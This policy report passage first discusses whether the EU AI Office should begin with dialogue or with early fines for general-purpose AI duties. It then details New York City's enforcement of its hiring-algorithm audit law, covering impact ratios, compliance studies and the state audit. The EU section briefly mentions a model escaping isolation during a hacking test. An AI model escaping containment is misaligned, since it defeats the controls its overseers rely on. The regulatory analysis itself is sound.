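The argument for starting with dialogue is strongest where nobody yet knows the right answer, such as how thoroughly a developer should isolate a model during a hacking test. The companies know more about this technical question than officials do, and they will probably explain their problems more frankly in a meeting than in a reply their lawyers have checked for admissions. The AI Office also has about 40 technical staff, and a single contested case would take them as much effort as many meetings. Losing its first case on the research exemption would weaken the Office's position in every later conversation.

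In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite also argued that regulators should generally begin with persuasion and move to harsher measures when persuasion fails. In their account, persuasion works because the company believes harsher measures will follow if it doesn't cooperate. A regulator that has never used such measures therefore has to convince companies that it will.

There are good reasons to use some of these enforcement powers soon. The duties for new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so providers had a year of dialogue before anyone could fine them. More than 30 companies still received formal questions about copyright, many of them presumably after ignoring informal ones. A company that paid for proper tests and published a full summary of its training data can also fairly complain if competitors that did neither face no consequences. And outsiders can't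 see what a confidential dialogue achieved, so they can't tell whether the regulator is being patient or is reluctant to act.

Politics could also make the Commission reluctant to enforce the rules. Many of the largest providers are American, and McNeil notes that recent EU fines on American technology companies have irritated President Trump. If the Commission held back for that reason, it could cite a long dialogue as the reason instead.

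The European Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that it can act early without imposing a fine early. The strictest duties for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X that December. Christoph argues that platforms took the law more seriously after the Commission began requesting information and publishing preliminary findings, although it fined nobody in the first year. The first fine, €120 million for X, came in December 2025, two years after the case opened. If a case against OpenAI or Anthropic opened in January 2027 and took as long, a fine would come in early 2029, when the models involved would probably be long out of use.

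The Commission would do better to treat clear duties differently from uncertain ones. It is easy to prove that a provider has failed to publish its training-data summary, answer a letter by the deadline or give evaluators access. An early fine for one of these violations would show other companies that the Commission is willing to use its powers. Dialogue suits uncertain questions, such as how well to isolate a model, provided the AI Office sets an end date and turns the result into binding commitments. The Commission can reopen a case if a company breaks one.

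OpenAI and Anthropic could offer commitments of this kind on how they contain models during hacking tests. The Commission could then get better isolation within months, without waiting for a court to decide how far the research exemption extends. But the exemption would remain just as unclear for the next developer whose model escaped.

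## New York City's hiring-algorithm law, from text to enforcement

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023, three years before the AI Office could enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Researchers and state auditors have since examined how the law works in practice, and their work makes it possible to follow one safeguard from the statute to the handling of complaints.

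The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires a yearly bias audit of a hiring tool by an independent auditor. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website before using the tool. Candidates who live in the city must get at least ten business days' notice, which tells them which characteristics the tool will assess and lets them request another selection process.

The statute defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" but doesn't specify who counts as independent or how to measure bias. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had to settle both questions in its rules, which it completed in April 2023, about three months after the law was due to take effect.

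| Blank | The 2021 law | What the 2023 rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The employer or employment agency | Nothing |
| Trigger | Use of a tool that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement | A narrow definition of "substantially" |
| Method | A test for unequal effects by sex, race and ethnicity | A formula, and rules on which data to use |
| Pass mark | None | None |
| Record | A summary on the employer's website | The figures it must contain; it stays up for six months after the tool's last use |
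| Check | An independent auditor | A definition of independence |
| Failure | A fine for a missing audit, summary or notice; no consequence for a bad result | Nothing |

### Which tools count, and who may audit them

DCWP's definition covers a tool only when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

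Suppose a supermarket hires cashiers with Shortlist, the invented hiring program. The program's score counts for 40% of the decision, a manager's reading of the application for another 40%, and the applicant's available hours for 20%. The supermarket needs no audit because the score ties with the manager's reading and so doesn't outweigh every other criterion. If the supermarket raises the score's share to 50% and cuts the manager's to 30%, it needs an audit, even though the program hasn't changed. Applicants can't see these weights.

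The rules also require that a computer at least partly chooses the tool's inputs or their importance, so a formula whose weights a recruiter set by hand falls outside the law. DCWP narrowed its first draft "to ensure greater focus". After more public comments, it slightly widened the technical part of the definition in the final version.

An auditor isn't independent if it helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, it also can't have an employment relationship with the employer or the tool's vendor, or a significant financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor can choose the auditor, and the rules don't require any specific qualifications. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

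### Working out the impact ratio

The rules are most precise about the arithmetic. For each group, the auditor calculates a selection rate, the share of applicants who move forward. Dividing it by the rate of the most selected group gives the impact ratio. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
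| Women | 150 | 30 | 20% | 0.67 |

The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women. If the tool scores applicants rather than selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

A ratio of 0.67 doesn't break any city rule. The employer has to publish the figure and can then keep using the tool. One example in the city's rules is a program that scores applicants for "culture fit", with a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. The example includes no suggestion that the employer should stop using it.

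The figure matters more under federal law, which restricts hiring practices with a disparate impact, meaning those that disadvantage one group, even unintentionally. Investigators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look further. The employer above would have reached 0.8 if it had selected 36 women. But a low ratio doesn't prove discrimination, since the groups may differ in relevant experience. Even a tool that picked people at random would have a ratio close to 1.

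Several choices within the rules can also change the result or hide a problem:

- **Pooled data.** An employer that contributes its own records can rely on an audit that combines several employers' data. If other users of the same tool selected 540 of 1,800 men and 405 of 1,350 women, the combined ratio would be 0.97, and the 0.67 would disappear.
- **The median.** Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The ratio is 1.00. If the employer then interviews the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a third of men's.
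- **Small groups.** In another of the city's examples, employers selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more would have made it 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still publish the group's size and selection rate.
- **Missing answers.** The auditor leaves out applicants whose sex or race is unknown and reports only how many there were. Suppose another 50 people applied for the job in the table without stating their sex, and the employer selected 20 of them. If all 50 were women, the true ratio would be 0.83. If all were men, it would be 0.63.

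The audit doesn't cover age, so the version of Shortlist that wrongly rejected 24% of qualified older applicants could have an excellent published audit.

### What 155 students found

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues tested whether job seekers could find this information (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They recruited 155 Cornell University students to search for the audits and notices of 391 employers. Each student acted as a job seeker and spent up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers, which turned up two more audits.

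The researchers found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Only 11 had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The researchers drew most of the sample from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the figures are weak evidence about employers of cashiers or warehouse staff. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

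The study doesn't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. If the study found no audit for an employer, that employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It might also not know about the law, still be looking for an auditor, have chosen not to publish its audit, or have published it where nobody can find it. An employer that posts no notice may lawfully be sending notices by email.

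The researchers call this "null compliance," meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are violating the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their letter, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One of the other three said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Another employer in the study published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

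The published results looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. There is reason to doubt that the tools are that fair, though they may be. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in the city.

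Employers also used the 2% exception to leave out a fifth of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups. The exception has a sound statistical basis, but it leaves the groups with the fewest applicants with the least information.

### What the state's auditors found

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published a report in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the report called the city's enforcement system "ineffective".

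The auditors first called 311, the city's general helpline, with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that staff sent many of the callers to other agencies and told one to complain to the employer accused of the violation. (Their consultancy sells audits under the law, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement.) The city didn't record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools. Its website had no clear instructions for filing such a complaint, and DCWP hadn't looked into why it received so few.

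Six months before the report, DCWP's commissioner at the time told a City Council committee that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She did not suggest that anything was wrong. Given the test calls, the low number of complaints is almost useless as evidence that employers were complying.

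The auditors also repeated some of DCWP's work. The agency had reviewed 32 companies with published audits, taken from lists by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, and had found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, which concerned the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of those who conducted them, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results.

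None of the 17 possible violations has been confirmed. But according to DLA Piper, DCWP judged possible violations without using its formal workbook for such reviews or consulting the city's technology office, though it could have done both. The 32 companies were among the few that had published anything. If the reviewers missed problems in documents they had, they were even less likely to find an employer that had published nothing.

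### Why the law produced so little

Some of these problems came from poor administration, which better training for helpline staff could fix. Others come from choices in the law and the rules.

The employer decides whether its tool is covered, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge that decision. An employer that wants to avoid an audit can describe the score as one factor among several. Wright and colleagues recommend covering any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result. This would cover some employers that give the score little weight, and it would remove one benefit of the present definition, which gives employers a reason to rely less on software. But applicants scored by the same tool would have the same protection at every employer, and an inspector could check coverage by looking at the product.

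The city also relied on complaints from people who can't see the tool. An applicant who gets no notice usually has no reason to suspect that software rejected the application, so an employer that breaks the notice rule also withholds the evidence a complainant would need. Even a lawful notice can be easy to miss, because the rules let the employer put it on the jobs section of its website. Candidates who see it can ask for a different selection process, but the rules don't require the employer to offer one, so DLA Piper overstates this provision when it describes it as a right to "opt out".

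Sources disagree about whether DCWP could investigate without first receiving a complaint. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the agency no power to do so. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law does allow such investigations and that the agency rarely used them. If the auditors are right, DCWP chose to rely mostly on complaints, though it had few resources to do more. Mayuga told the Council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the work. The Council gave enforcement to the consumer agency even though the city already had a Commission on Human Rights that enforces its discrimination laws.

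The law also places duties on employers that, for some purposes, would fit vendors better. Most employers rent their tools from vendors, and neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the model or its training data. The city had little choice, because it can regulate employers within its borders but not a software company in another state. Employers also often lack data on applicants' race and sex, so auditors must rely on what applicants chose to disclose.

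Finally, publishing a bad result can cost an employer more than hiding it. The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, although the law doesn't specify whether a violation is per tool, per applicant or per job posting. That is a substantial sum for most employers, but DCWP rarely took action, and as with the EU's fines, the chance of paying matters as much as the amount. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit, which could cost far more. The law gives employers that publish honestly no protection from such suits.

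### What can be said for the law

Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University who wrote a book on hiring software, told SHRM, an association for human-resources staff, that the law was "absolutely toothless". But the researchers who documented its failures think it is most likely to help by making employers measure what their tools do, discuss the results, and consider whether they need the tools at all. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) likewise found that some employers had begun to avoid the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law.

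This effect is real, but it isn't clearly good. Nobody has to publish impact ratios for human recruiters, so an employer that drops a tool with a ratio of 0.85 may go back to a manager whose ratio would be 0.7. Nobody has the data to tell whether the law has made hiring fairer, as it was meant to.

There is also a case for having no pass mark. A fixed limit of 0.8 would fail some tools because of one or two applicants in a small group, and pass a tool that treats every group equally badly. Publishing the figures lets job seekers, journalists and federal investigators judge each one in context. Wright and colleagues still prefer a minimum, even an arbitrary one, because an employer with a poor result now has more reason to withhold it than to improve the tool.

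The argument for publication alone has also weakened since 2021, because it depends on someone acting on the figures. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that the Trump administration is attacking the protection against disparate impact. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination. The protection is still part of the Civil Rights Act, so rejected applicants can still sue. But if federal investigators lose interest in low ratios, employers will have less to fear from publishing them and less reason to fix them.

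### A tougher agency with the same law

DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it had relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to record complaints properly, train staff across its divisions, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools.

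The agency declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also wouldn't commit to investigating all the possible violations the auditors had found, though it might look at some. These refusals undermine its defence, because an agency that doesn't look for violations will have little evidence of them, however common they are.

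Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and appointed Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, as DCWP commissioner. By April, law firms were telling clients to reassess their compliance, for example in Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). DCWP has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in the autumn Levine set out a strategy for AI that emphasises enforcing existing city laws.

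The Council has done less. A bill that would have put DCWP on a task force about AI and the civil service became City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which instead orders the city's technology department to study how AI tools affect municipal employees. The law doesn't change what private employers have to do.

Levine could still fix several of the problems without the Council. DCWP wrote the narrow definition of "substantially", so it can propose a broader one, although the proposed rules that WilmerHale lists concern hidden fees and AI chatbots. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas. If that power extends to hiring tools, DCWP could ask a sample of large employers which software they use and how much weight they give its scores. The answers would show for the first time how many of the employers that published no audit should have done so. But the statute sets the fines,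 and only the Council can raise them.
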